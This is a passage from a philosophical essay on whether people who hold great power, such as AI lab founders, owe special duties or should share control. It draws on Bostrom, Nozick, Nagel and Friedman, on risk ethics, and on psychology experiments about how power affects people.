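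He also argues that power doesn't disappear when a society takes it from the people who hold it. "Power has to be allocated", he writes, and if the police have too little of it, ruthless people will have more. Similarly, a donor who runs 200 clinics would betray her patients by handing the clinics to a regional council whose leaders would sell the medicines.

This is a good argument against that particular transfer, but the donor could find a better recipient, or she could keep running the clinics and let the patients appoint an auditor who can block her spending.

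Henrekson's argument also depends on where the power came from, because it defends power that a group has given to someone and presumably could take back. He accepts the psychologist Dacher Keltner's "power paradox", the idea that power can lead people to lose the qualities that won it for them. If that happens, a group that can't withdraw power is stuck with a leader who no longer has the qualities it chose him for. The steward in Luke's parable had to answer to his master when the master came home. The founder of an AI lab may have good power over the engineers who chose to work for her, but the translators whose work her models replace did not give her power over them.

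### Being able to act in time

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are good inventions, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks it is luck that nobody has drawn a black ball yet. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But suppose anybody could make one with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Very few people want to destroy a city, but among billions, hundreds would, out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

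His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what they like, nothing can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

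If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, someone needs to have the power to prevent a disaster before one threatens. Countries can take decades to agree on a treaty, but a dangerous discovery might be misused within days or even hours. Bostrom concludes that the world would need extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Under his hypothesis, one superpower would be enough if it were so dominant that it could impose protective measures on everyone else in an emergency.

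This is probably the best reason anyone has given for concentrating great power in a few hands, but it justifies less than a steward might hope. Bostrom does not say whether such power would be good overall. He points out that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative, and that a surveillance system built for emergencies could make tyranny easier. He also argues only for the power to stop catastrophes and to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns. Being able to stop anyone from releasing a plague would not give a government the right to decide how much work machines should do. He suggests designing the surveillance system to run only when several independent parties give permission, which would be a form of shared control.

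Robin Hanson, another economist, doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see a data series that shows this, and he worries that people make bad policy when they plan around extreme cases. His objections are a reason not to build worldwide surveillance because of a thought experiment, but a much weaker reason to publish the instructions for a weapon already known to work.

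### Copying a capability and sharing a decision

Suppose an AI model could help someone design a dangerous virus, and every organisation that has the model has a 1% chance of misusing it. The figure is invented, but the way the risk grows doesn't depend on it. If each of *n* organisations has its own copy, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them misuses it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

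If each organisation that holds a technology has an independent 1% chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one will do so is about 10% with 10 organisations and about 63% with 100. A founder who gave copies to 99 others, each as trustworthy as herself, would put everybody in more danger by making misuse more likely than not.

Another way to share the model would be for two organisations to hold it jointly, so that nobody could use it unless both agreed. The chance that both would agree to misuse it would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, which is a hundredth of the risk from a single holder. Some banks similarly require two keys to open a vault. The surgeon also shares a decision in this sense, since she normally can't operate until her patient consents. So the danger of spreading a harmful capability can be a reason to share control of it, even though it is a reason not to copy it.

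A steward might reply that a second key can also block a good use. Suppose the model could help stop an epidemic, and each key holder has a 90% chance of recognising this and agreeing to use it.

| Who holds the model | Chance of misuse | Chance of the good use |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 90% |
| Ten holders with a copy each | 10% | almost 100% |
| Two holders who must both agree | 0.01% | 81% |
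| Ten holders who must all agree | almost zero | 35% |
| Three holders, any two of whom must agree | 0.03% | 97% |

The steward is right about vetoes, since ten vetoes would block the good use about two times out of three. But the three holders in the last row do better than the single holder on both counts, because two of them can overrule a third who is malicious or too timid.

These figures assume that the holders decide independently and that nobody can bypass the rule requiring them to agree. Either assumption could fail in a real arrangement. If the holders are close allies with the same enemy, they may all want to misuse the model on the same day, and the risk could be nearly as high as with a single holder. And because an AI model is a computer file, if each holder has the whole file, only a promise keeps them from using it alone. Joint control therefore needs some physical or technical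 lock, and the holders may also have to meet quickly enough to deal with an emergency.

### Well-meaning people who act alone

When many people hold the same power, one of them can do harm by mistake as well as by misuse. In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

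*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. When several people can each take some action alone, the one who takes it will tend to be the one who most overestimates its benefits, even if they all want what is best for everyone. In one version of the paper's model, the harm from an action is about as large as the typical error in each person's estimate, so each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly believing that the action would do good. The chance that at least one of *N* people goes ahead is then 1 − 0.84ᴺ, or about 50% for four people and 97% for twenty. This is the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, because the most mistaken person decides for everyone instead of the majority.

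Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", by which people in this position should become reluctant enough to act alone that the group no longer acts too often. They could share their evidence first. If they can't talk to each other, each could demand a larger expected benefit before acting, because whoever has the highest estimate has probably made an error. Or they could keep their own opinions but defer to the group. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference the next year settled on safety guidelines.

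A steward could welcome part of this argument, since leaving a power with one holder also removes the curse. The paper's example is a rule that the tallest person decides. But that person would still be wrong about the harmful action 16% of the time, whereas a majority of five independent people would be wrong only about 3% of the time. So the curse is a reason to prevent many people from acting separately, but it doesn't show that one person should decide alone. The curse also gives a founder a reason for doubt. If four other labs could have released a similar model and chose not to, then before releasing hers she should ask what they noticed.

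Conformity also has drawbacks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders. They also admit that conformity might not have made history go better, but they suspect that people remember the successful rebels and forget the others. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case against them on that admission.

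Ellsberg gave the public information it could use to judge its own government, so he took control from a few officials and spread it more widely. Releasing a dangerous capability, for example by publishing the design of a weapon, is different because it lets any single reader act without the agreement of the rest.

### "If I do not hold it, someone worse will"

A steward may accept all of this but say that she has no such choice, because if she closes her lab, others will build the same technology with less care. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined a simpler version of this defence in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says that if he refuses, somebody else will take the job.

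Glover judged actions by their consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that he therefore accepted that taking the job isn't wrong if the scientist's choice really makes no difference. But he thought people are too quick to believe that their choices make none. He imagined 100 bandits who come upon 100 villagers, each of whom has a plate of 100 baked beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice losing one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm, which is one whole lunch. An engineer who makes a dangerous system arrive a few hours sooner may likewise do real harm if hundreds of her colleagues do the same.

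The scientist may also be harder to replace than he claims. The laboratory presumably offered him the job because it thought he was better than the next candidate. In that case, his country will probably get its weapons sooner if he accepts.

"Someone worse will do it" is a stronger defence than "someone else will". Glover discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but will spare nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Jim has a terrible but real reason to shoot, even if Williams was right that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. A lab founder who builds something dangerous to prevent a worse version is in a similar position. But Jim can see the captain's threat, while the founder has to predict what her rivals will do, and she stands to become rich and famous if she believes her prediction.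 Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* observes that people mostly use this kind of argument when they have something to gain from it.

### Rotblat's departure

The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on the same defence and then gave it up. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he raised the idea with colleagues in Britain. He recalled persuading himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter the Germans from using theirs, and that they should never use it, even against Germany (Rotblat, 1985, *Leaving the bomb project*).

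Joseph Rotblat reached Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project was designing the American bomb, early in 1944. The project needed such enormous resources that he doubted Germany could match it, but according to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. In March he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say that its purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, though The New York Review of Books reports that this was not what finally made him leave. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb long before, and he resigned. In *Retrospective*, Holdren describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

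His departure didn't stop the United States from dropping atomic bombs on two Japanese cities the following August. Someone who counts only direct effects might conclude he could just as well have stayed. Glover would count indirect effects too, since he thought acts of moral independence help create a climate in which people defer less to the powerful. Rotblat's resignation can have done little to create that climate at the time, because he didn't publicly explain it until 1985. But he spent the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

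Whatever difference he made, he accepted that his reason for taking part could stop applying. He had named who would be worse to have the bomb, so he could check whether they were still a threat. Bostrom notes that many of the project's scientists had justified their work by the danger of a Nazi bomb, yet kept working after Germany's defeat. Some of them may have had good new reasons, such as ending the war with Japan. But someone who keeps the same job while their reasons for it change should suspect that they would have kept it whatever the reasons.

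### When every rival says the same

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders draws on Rotblat's example to reflect on his three years at OpenAI. He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad because it is better for the world if you win than if somebody else does. But everybody in a race can give this justification. If the heads of five labs each believe that theirs is the most responsible, at least four of them are wrong, and by acting on that belief they may push each other to take risks that none of them would take alone. Bostrom describes how a leading developer could have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

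The defence may still be true in some cases. One of the five may really be the most careful, and the world might be worse off if she alone dropped out. But her sincerity doesn't show that she is the most careful, since her rivals may be just as sincere. She needs evidence of a kind her rivals couldn't equally well give about themselves.

Saunders suggests several checks on this defence. Before starting, anyone considering a race should write down the conditions under which they would stop, such as having a comfortable lead. They should check how close their rivals really are, to avoid racing against imagined competition. They should also ask how much worse it would be if a particular rival won, and weigh this against the danger that racing adds. Finally, they should make a serious attempt at negotiation, which has few downsides compared with a race, and avoid giving power to unaccountable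 people.

The offer to negotiate is useful even if it fails. A founder who races only because her rivals do should be willing to stop if they stop too and inspectors can verify it. If they accept, she no longer has a reason to race. If one of them refuses terms that would bind her equally, his refusal is better evidence than her opinion of herself that he is the worse of the two.

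## The view that the powerful have no special duties

Suppose a journalist asks the founder of an AI lab why she won't share control of it. She might answer that she owes people exactly what everyone else owes them, that she built the company honestly and so nobody has a right to her help, that she never agreed to look after the public, or that she works for her shareholders. Sceptics about the duties of the powerful often fail to distinguish these answers, but someone can accept any one of them and reject the other three, and they excuse the founder from different things.

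### The same rules for everyone

Price (2008), in *Leadership Ethics*, defends the Kantian view that nothing distinctive about leadership justifies everyday leaders, such as a city politician or the head of a company, in breaking moral rules. Some leaders know that morality forbids what they are doing but believe that the prohibition doesn't apply to them, whereas many people assume that leaders break rules out of selfishness, because they think they can get away with it. Hartman (2006), in *Understanding Ethical Failures in Leadership*, a review of an earlier book by Price, explains that a leader believes she is exempt because she thinks she has special obligations to her group that allow her to do things other people may not do.

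Price replies that a leader who lies to her followers needs a good moral reason, just as anyone else would. She can't claim an exemption while admitting that her case is morally the same as an ordinary liar's. For example, if the head of a company may lie to a gunman about where her staff are hiding, a cleaner may tell the same lie.

The same rule can still require much more of a powerful person. Everyone must take care not to drop things on people. A man carrying a vase downstairs only has to hold on to it, while a crane operator has to train, check the cables and close the street.

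The view is hard to distinguish in practice from the capacity principle, which also applies to everyone. Suppose a minister learns that a dam is about to burst. A defender of the capacity principle would say that she must warn the towns below because she is best able to, and a Kantian could say that anyone with her knowledge and authority would have to warn them. If she resigned that morning, both would say that the duty passed to her successor.

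The two views may give different answers when a powerful person could do good by breaking a rule. Suppose the founder could stop a reckless rival from overtaking her by lying to a regulator about her own safety tests. Someone who cared only about results might tell her to lie. Price would say she could lie only if a clerk with an equally good reason could. But this is a disagreement about lying, and someone who accepts the capacity principle can add that people must remedy harms honestly. So I think it is plausible that everyone has the same basic duties, but accepting this does little to reduce what the powerful owe.

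Kantian premises may even lead to a duty to share power. In *A Kantian theory of leadership*, Bowie (2000) argues that because Kant valued autonomy so highly, a good leader should enrich the autonomy of followers and turn them into leaders. Price could accept this as a general duty to respect autonomy, applied to someone who has followers.

### Whether heroes do more than they have to

In the film *Spider-Man 2*, Peter Parker gives up being Spider-Man to save his studies and his private life, and crime in New York rises by 75%. *On the Moral Duties of the Super-Powerful and Super-Heroic*, by the philosopher Christopher Robichaud (2005), argues that he is permitted to quit. Robichaud distinguishes negative duties, which forbid harming people, from positive duties, which require helping them. Negative duties are stronger and bind everyone, whatever their role. Positive duties leave more choice,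 so Peter may help people by fighting crime or by doing medical research. Becoming a superhero is therefore supererogatory, meaning good to do but not wrong to leave undone. On this view, great power brings "at most an obligation not to harm others by misusing it".

Someone who does become a superhero takes on new duties and still has the old ones. Batman must not break into houses or beat suspects for information, because the laws that forbid the police from doing so reflect duties that everyone has.

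Robichaud's argument shows that Peter needn't make a career of using his powers, but it doesn't show that he is permitted to let a burglar run past when he could easily stop him. The argument is most convincing when Peter spends his time on research that helps people. If he gave up crime-fighting to watch television for forty years, he might have failed in an imperfect duty to do some good with his abilities.

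Rabinowitz, in *With great power comes marginally more responsibility*, takes a position between this view and the proverb. He thinks superpowers increase a person's responsibility up to a threshold, which depends on how far using them would keep him from other things he values. Spider-Man has to carry out every rescue himself, so a duty to save everyone he could would take all his time. A billionaire can hire people to give his money away, so the threshold limits his duty much less than it limits Spider-Man's.

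The head of an AI lab can hire people to test her models, but she may still find it a burden to decide alone whether to release them. That burden is a poor excuse for deciding badly, because she can share the decision. Continuations' blog post *Universal Moral Core Principle 2* similarly suggests that people who find their power a burden can seek advice or give some of it up.

### Justly held wealth and the duty to help

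Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which includes the four suitors example, also sets out his "entitlement theory" of property. Under this theory, a person is entitled to something if she acquired it justly when nobody owned it, or if someone who was entitled to it gave or sold it to her voluntarily. If people acquired things unjustly in the past, that must be put right. Otherwise, how much people have and how badly others need it don't affect who is entitled to what.

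Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. A million fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch him play, and he ends the season with $250,000. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to give it to him, so Nozick thinks nobody can complain that he now has more than they do. Chamberlain is free to give his money to the poor, but Nozick considers taxing his earnings to help them on a par with forced labour, because it makes him work some hours for other people's purposes.

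Nagel replies in *Ruthlessness in Public Life* that taxation within proper limits is acceptable, whatever people call it. If a man who earns $2,000 a year points a gun at a man who earns $100,000 and takes his wallet, that is robbery. If the government takes part of the second man's salary to pay for the first man's health care, that is legitimate, because a public institution imposes the tax impersonally, answers to voters and must respect constitutional rights. Nozick would not accept this, since he thought a state has only the rights that individuals give it. But even his theory limits what powerful owners may do. He held that nobody may acquire property in a way that leaves others worse off than if it had stayed unowned. So if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes for the water.

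Jan Narveson, another libertarian philosopher, goes further and denies any general duty to make other people better off. Narveson (2003), in *We Don't Owe Them a Thing!*, accepts that people are responsible for the evils they inflict and owe the victims compensation, wherever they live, but holds that those who have inflicted none are not at fault for others' poverty. Narveson (2004), in *Welfare and Wealth, Poverty and Justice in Today's World*, argues that a rational morality for everyone has to be built on everyone's interests, which he thinks include substantial freedoms but not substantial entitlements to other people's help. He expects trade to do more for the poor than aid, so he wants governments to remove barriers to commerce. If he is right about trade, it is still important for powerful governments to stop restricting it.

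Someone could accept Narveson's starting point and reject his conclusion. A rule requiring easy rescues seems to be in nearly everyone's interest, because it would rarely inconvenience them and might save their life or their child's. Pablo Gilabert (2006), in *Basic Positive Duties of Justice*, argues that some duties to help can be enforceable duties of justice, and responds to Narveson in particular. The very rich might gain less from a rescue rule because they can pay for bodyguards and private doctors. But if they could reject it for that reason, the resulting morality would partly reflect their bargaining power.

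Davis defends a still stricter view, which he calls "rights minimalism". It forbids people from interfering with each other in certain ways but never requires them to help anyone unless they have voluntarily taken on that responsibility. He draws on a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who imagines that she is dying and that only the touch of the actor Henry Fonda's hand can save her. She has no right to make him fly across the country. Thomson thinks she has no right to his help even if he is standing across the room, though it would be indecent of him to refuse.

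In *The Strength and Scope of Duty*, Davis (2023) explains how someone's need can be important without creating a duty. He distinguishes two strengths that a reason can have. A reason with great justifying strength makes it reasonable to sacrifice a lot, and a reason with great requiring strength makes it wrong not to. A keen traveller may have good reason to spend a year's savings on a holiday, but nobody thinks she has to. Davis thinks other people's needs can similarly justify giving away a house or a pension but can't require it, so he calls effective altruists "moral heroes".

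Davis also favours the idea that an act is morally required only if others could, in principle, make someone do it without violating his rights. Nobody may drag Fonda across the room, so on this view he isn't required to go. Davis doubts that a wrong could be enough of other people's business for them to blame the wrongdoer but not to stop him. But this seems to happen often. If a man refuses to visit his dying mother out of spite, his sisters may reasonably blame him, though they may not force him to go.

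Rights minimalism implies that a man who lets a child drown in a pond violates no duty, and most people would consider this absurd. Davis replies that nobody should trust their intuitions about aid, because people want to keep their money, look generous or agree with their political party. He would rather accept an extremely demanding theory or a minimal one than a compromise designed to fit such intuitions.

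But Davis's own argument seems to need a similar intuition. Some philosophers accept that if an evil billionaire offered to end world poverty in exchange for permission to murder you, you would have to let him. Davis thinks this view makes your rights too easy to override. If most people's certainty about the pond is not evidence, it is hard to see why his certainty about the billionaire is. He can say that he relies on a principle, the separateness of persons, but he admits that the argument will persuade only those who think the principle important enough.

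Rights minimalism would do little to protect a large fortune, because it covers only a person's right to her own body. Davis takes no position on whether governments should redistribute property, so a sceptic who wants to protect an investor's billion dollars from taxation needs Nozick's theory.

### Duties that people take on

In *The Ethics of Omission* (2019), Gregory Schwartz argues that people mistake a correlation between power and responsibility for a causal link. The two often occur together, but only because consent often creates both. His examples include elected spider-men. An election might matter because the voters give a man powers to fight crime and he agrees to use them for their benefit, whereas a man who gets his powers from a spider has made no such agreement. This could also explain why older versions of the proverb were mostly about stewards and representatives, who had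 accepted a trust.

Schwartz also discusses *R v Stone and Dobinson*, an English manslaughter case from 1977. John Stone, who was almost blind and partly deaf, lived with Gwendoline Dobinson and took in his sister Fanny as a lodger. Fanny ate too little, became bedridden, and died with infected sores. Stone and Dobinson had made feeble attempts to find her a doctor. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions because they had taken on the duty of caring for her. They had very little power to help. A doctor driving past the house would have been far better able to save her but would have had no legal duty to do so.

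The case supports Schwartz, since it shows that people with little power can have heavy responsibilities. But it also shows that taking on a duty may require little consent. Stone and Dobinson didn't sign anything, but they let Fanny live in their house, and Dobinson washed her and brought her food, until she depended on them. If people can take on duties this way, an AI company might do so by encouraging hospitals to rely on its model, even if its contract disclaims all responsibility.

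Consent alone is a poor explanation of the duties that come with power. If duties came only from consent, a dictator who seized a country would owe its people less than a president who had promised to serve them. Schwartz claims only that consent is often the common cause of power and duty, so he need not accept this conclusion. But a founder who says "I never agreed to that" is relying on the stronger claim, under which she would owe people less because she took power without asking anyone.

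### Duties to the owners

*The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, a 1970 essay by the economist Milton Friedman, is the best-known argument that managers should serve their shareholders. Friedman argued that a manager works for the company's owners, so she should run it as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and ethical custom. If she cuts pollution by more than the law requires and more than is good for the business, she is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or staff. Friedman compared this to imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, which nobody elected her to do. He accepted that she may do what she likes with her own salary, and that the founders of a hospital can tell its manager to care for patients instead of making a profit.

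Like the republicans who object to domination, Friedman was concerned about unaccountable power. He worried that managers would use other people's money to pursue their own idea of the public good, and that voters couldn't remove them. He was therefore arguing for restraining managers' power as well as against a duty to use it for good causes.

*Continuations* objects that Friedman recognised only markets and elections as legitimate limits on power, and left out philosophy, religion and culture. The objection is slightly unfair, because his rule includes ethical custom. But people have had little time to develop customs about a technology that is only a few years old. His division of labour also depends on governments passing adequate laws in time, so a company that lobbies against a safety law can't excuse itself by pointing out that it broke no law.

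A manager's duty to her employers can't cancel her duties to everyone else. Nagel points out that a hit man who signs a contract with the Mafia still has no duty to kill gamblers who owe it money. Similarly, a company's owners can't authorize her to do what would be wrong for them to do themselves. If she owns most of the voting shares, she is largely following her own instructions anyway.

Nagel was mainly interested in why public office seems to free people from ordinary morality. Part of his explanation is that officials accept strict rules against using office for private gain. If they take no bribes, they and others can come to feel that what they do officially isn't really their own act. He observed that several officials he held responsible for criminal policies in the Vietnam War later held respected positions, including the presidencies of the World Bank and the Ford Foundation,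 which they would not have been given if they had taken bribes.

Some of this freedom is justified. A government may tax and conscript people, though a private person may not, and officials may give more weight to overall results than individuals usually do. But Nagel thinks a role like this is legitimate only within a larger set of institutions. A legislature can concentrate on results partly because courts protect people's rights against it. The head of an AI lab who decides that some people must lose for the greater good is reasoning like a legislator, but without an electorate or a constitutional court to stop her. If she does wrong, she may partly blame the institution she works in, but Nagel thinks this excuse becomes less plausible as a person's power and independence increase, so it is weaker for a founder than for a junior engineer.

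He is more lenient about private power. He imagines an immensely powerful giant living among millions of ordinary people. He doubts that the giant would have to act mainly for the general good, since the giant would presumably have his own life to lead.

### Risks imposed on other people

Nozick, Narveson and Davis all accept that people must not harm others in ways that violate their rights, however little help they owe them. The powerful have far more opportunities to break this rule, so even a sceptic about special duties may have to accept that the powerful have large duties to restrain their use of power.

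Most dangerous acts create only a risk of harm, and it is hard to say when imposing a risk wrongs someone. Nozick himself asked how small the chance of violating a person's rights must be before imposing it no longer violates them. If any chance is too much, nobody may drive a car. But if only actual harm counts, a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger does nothing wrong as long as the gun doesn't fire.

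The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition because drivers endanger one another but all benefit from the roads and have to follow the same rules. The man with the gun can't justify the risk to the sleeper in this way.

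Now suppose an AI lab wants to train a system that has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. With a world population of 8 billion, the expected number of deaths is

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000.

This is an average over two possible outcomes, a 999-in-1,000 chance that nobody dies and a 1-in-1,000 chance that everybody does. A patient might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying to have an operation she wants, but her surgeon may not impose that risk on her without asking. The lab would be imposing it on 8 billion people, most of whom have never heard of the lab. If everybody died, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, which is Narveson's usual remedy.

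The lab's best reply is that the system might cure diseases and save more than 8 million lives. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their expected results, would have to take this seriously, but a strict sceptic can't easily use it. He has refused to help strangers on the grounds that their needs, however great, can't override his rights. By the same reasoning, the benefits to future patients can't override the rights of the people he endangers. He also thinks he wouldn't wrong anyone by failing to cure them, so he does nothing wrong by waiting. The sceptic is therefore less free than the utilitarian to take the gamble.

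He could ask for consent, but 8 billion people will never all agree, and giving everyone a veto would let any one person stop a technology with worldwide risks. Hansson's test is more practical because it requires a fair distribution of risks and benefits, not unanimous consent. But it is hard to see how a lab could show that the distribution was fair while it alone decided what was fair. The people exposed to the risks, or representatives they can remove, would need some control over how much risk the lab may take.

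They would also have a reason to want an independent estimate of the risk. If the lab believes the chance of disaster is 0.001% and outside experts believe it is 0.1%, the expected number of deaths is 80,000 by the lab's estimate and 8 million by the experts' estimate.

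## What experiments show about people who are given power

A lab's estimate of the risk it imposes on everyone else is less reliable if holding power has worsened its leaders' judgment. The historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. If he was right, that strengthens the argument for humility and weakens the case for stewardship.

Counting corrupt officials wouldn't show whether power corrupts people because, as Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues point out in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, those who are already corrupt may be the ones who seek power. Psychologists try to avoid this problem by choosing people at random and giving them power, or at least making them feel powerful.

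### Kipnis's managers

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to manage workers they could not see. Half the managers could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them. The other half could only try to persuade them. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis had arranged for every manager to receive equally good work.

The managers with more power used it and thought less of their workers. They rated the same work lower, credited more of it to their own control, and were less interested in meeting the workers socially. This is the kind of mistake the humility argument predicts. A founder who can fire anyone may similarly come to believe that her engineers work hard only because she makes them.

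But the experiment included only 28 people, and nobody seems to have repeated it on a large scale, so it is better evidence of how power might affect people than of how it usually does.

### Seeing things from another person's side

In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues published experiments testing whether power makes people worse at taking other people's perspectives. In one, 57 students wrote about either a time when they had power over somebody or a time when somebody had power over them. Each then drew a capital E on their own forehead. About 33% of those who had recalled having power drew it facing the way they would read it themselves, so that it was backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others.

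This result has not held up well. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) tried to reproduce ten known psychological effects, including this one, in *Many Labs 3*. They used a far larger sample than the original study, with 2,696 people from 20 university participant pools and another 737 online. FORRT's online record of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* and quotes the study's conclusion that there was no evidence of an effect.

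Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the drawing task in person and online. An American online sample showed a difference in the predicted direction, but the other samples did not. In the original experiment, students who had recalled having power had about 3.6 times the odds of drawing the self-centred E. The overall odds ratio in the replications was 0.85, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. A small effect is still possible, but one as large as the original is unlikely.

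Asking people to remember having power may also be a poor substitute for giving them some. Mead (2018) notes that people who recalled a time when they had power gained self-esteem, but people given actual power over a group task did not. Bendahan and colleagues say that people asked to imagine being powerful may guess what the experimenter expects and behave accordingly.

### Leaders who divided money

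Bendahan and colleagues gave business students in Switzerland power over real payments. In their first experiment, 162 of 478 students became leaders at random, and each leader chose once, anonymously, how much to pay himself and his followers. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower received 190. A leader could choose more equal payments, or take 50 extra points and reduce his followers' combined payment by 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points and reduce their followers' combined payment by 180.

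The experimenters counted leaders as more powerful if they had three followers instead of one, or four options instead of three. The table shows how likely leaders were to enrich themselves at the group's expense.

| Followers | Options | Most the leader could gain | What this would cost each follower | Chance of a selfish choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 60 | 39% |
| 3 | 3 | 50 | 20 | 61% |
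| 1 | 4 | 150 | 180 | 59% |
| 3 | 4 | 150 | 60 | 78% |

The second experiment had 168 leaders, who each made 15 decisions. Beforehand, all participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed the selfish option. The experimenters then gave 72 leaders two more followers after the fifth decision and an even more selfish option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those with less power never took it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those with more power. Leaders earned about $59 on average, a large sum for a student.

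Leaders who scored high on a personality test for honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but as the experiment went on, power did not have a clearly smaller effect on them than on other leaders. Power had a larger effect on people with more testosterone. These results give little support to the idea that society should simply put honest people in charge, although a sample of 168 could easily miss a modest benefit of honesty.

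Perhaps the leaders took more because there was more to take or because the losses were spread more thinly, and not because power changed them. With three followers, when a leader took the extra 50 points, each follower lost 20 points instead of 60, so the harm may have seemed smaller, as it did to Glover's bandits when they took one bean from every plate. The fourth option also tripled the prize.

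The remedy would depend on whether leaders are tempted by what they can take or power changes what they care about. If the problem is temptation, limiting what they can take might be enough, and they could still make decisions alone. If power changes what they care about, they might find ways around the limit. Either explanation is still a reason to worry about high office, because it usually offers larger rewards and spreads the losses over more people.

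### When people with power give more

Wade-Benzoni told Medical Xpress (2015) that earlier research had found that power made people more selfish towards their contemporaries. Tost, Wade-Benzoni and Johnson (2015), in *Noblesse oblige emerges (with time)*, found the opposite effect in four experiments. Participants divided resources, mostly money, between themselves and others, and the experimenters varied how powerful the participants felt. According to Kosdrosky (2015), in *As power grows, so does generosity*, people who felt powerful gave more when they knew their decisions would affect others in the future. The researchers attribute this to the responsibility that powerful people felt when they saw how much those others depended on them.

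People can also feel responsible for those who depend on them now. Tost and Johnson (2019) argue in *The prosocial side of power* that a boss in a team or company is expected to be kind to her subordinates, and that having power over them makes her notice that they depend on her. Both lead her to feel responsible for them. This is close to Goodin's idea that vulnerability creates duties, although it describes what people feel rather than what they owe.

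In experiments by the social psychologist Kai Sassenberg and his colleagues, people who thought of power as a responsibility were more willing to take advice than people who thought of it as an opportunity. But they also found power less attractive. If the same is true outside the laboratory, the people who compete hardest for power may be the ones who see it mainly as a chance to do what they want.

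AI labs and large donors often say that they are acting for future generations, and they can take some comfort from these findings. But the participants in Tost's experiments shared benefits, not control. A founder who feels responsible for people not yet born may give generously to them and still ignore objections from people alive today. She might even become surer that she should decide for everyone.

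### What the combined results show

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, help show whether such conflicting findings form a pattern. The most thorough one on the effects of power is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Tyler Sabey, which covers 813 samples and 269,534 participants. It tests Dacher Keltner and colleagues' 2003 theory that power makes people notice rewards, feel good and act freely, while a lack of power makes them watch for threats and hold back. The evidence supported the theory, and feelings explained more of the change in behaviour than thoughts did.

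Power can make people bolder in both good and bad ways. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) reports that research links power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Sabey compares power to caffeine, which enhances what is already there, and advises companies to choose or train their leaders carefully.

Boldness can lead even a good leader to make harmful mistakes. A kind and honest founder who has become more willing to take risks may release a model too early, and if the release can't be undone, her kindness will not do much to limit the harm.

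In *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior*, Zhang and Wei (2024) combined 132 samples and found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, meaning the respect a person gets from others, was associated with less. This fits Henrekson's claim that power works well when a group gives it to people it respects, but it doesn't prove it, since people may respect those who already behave well.

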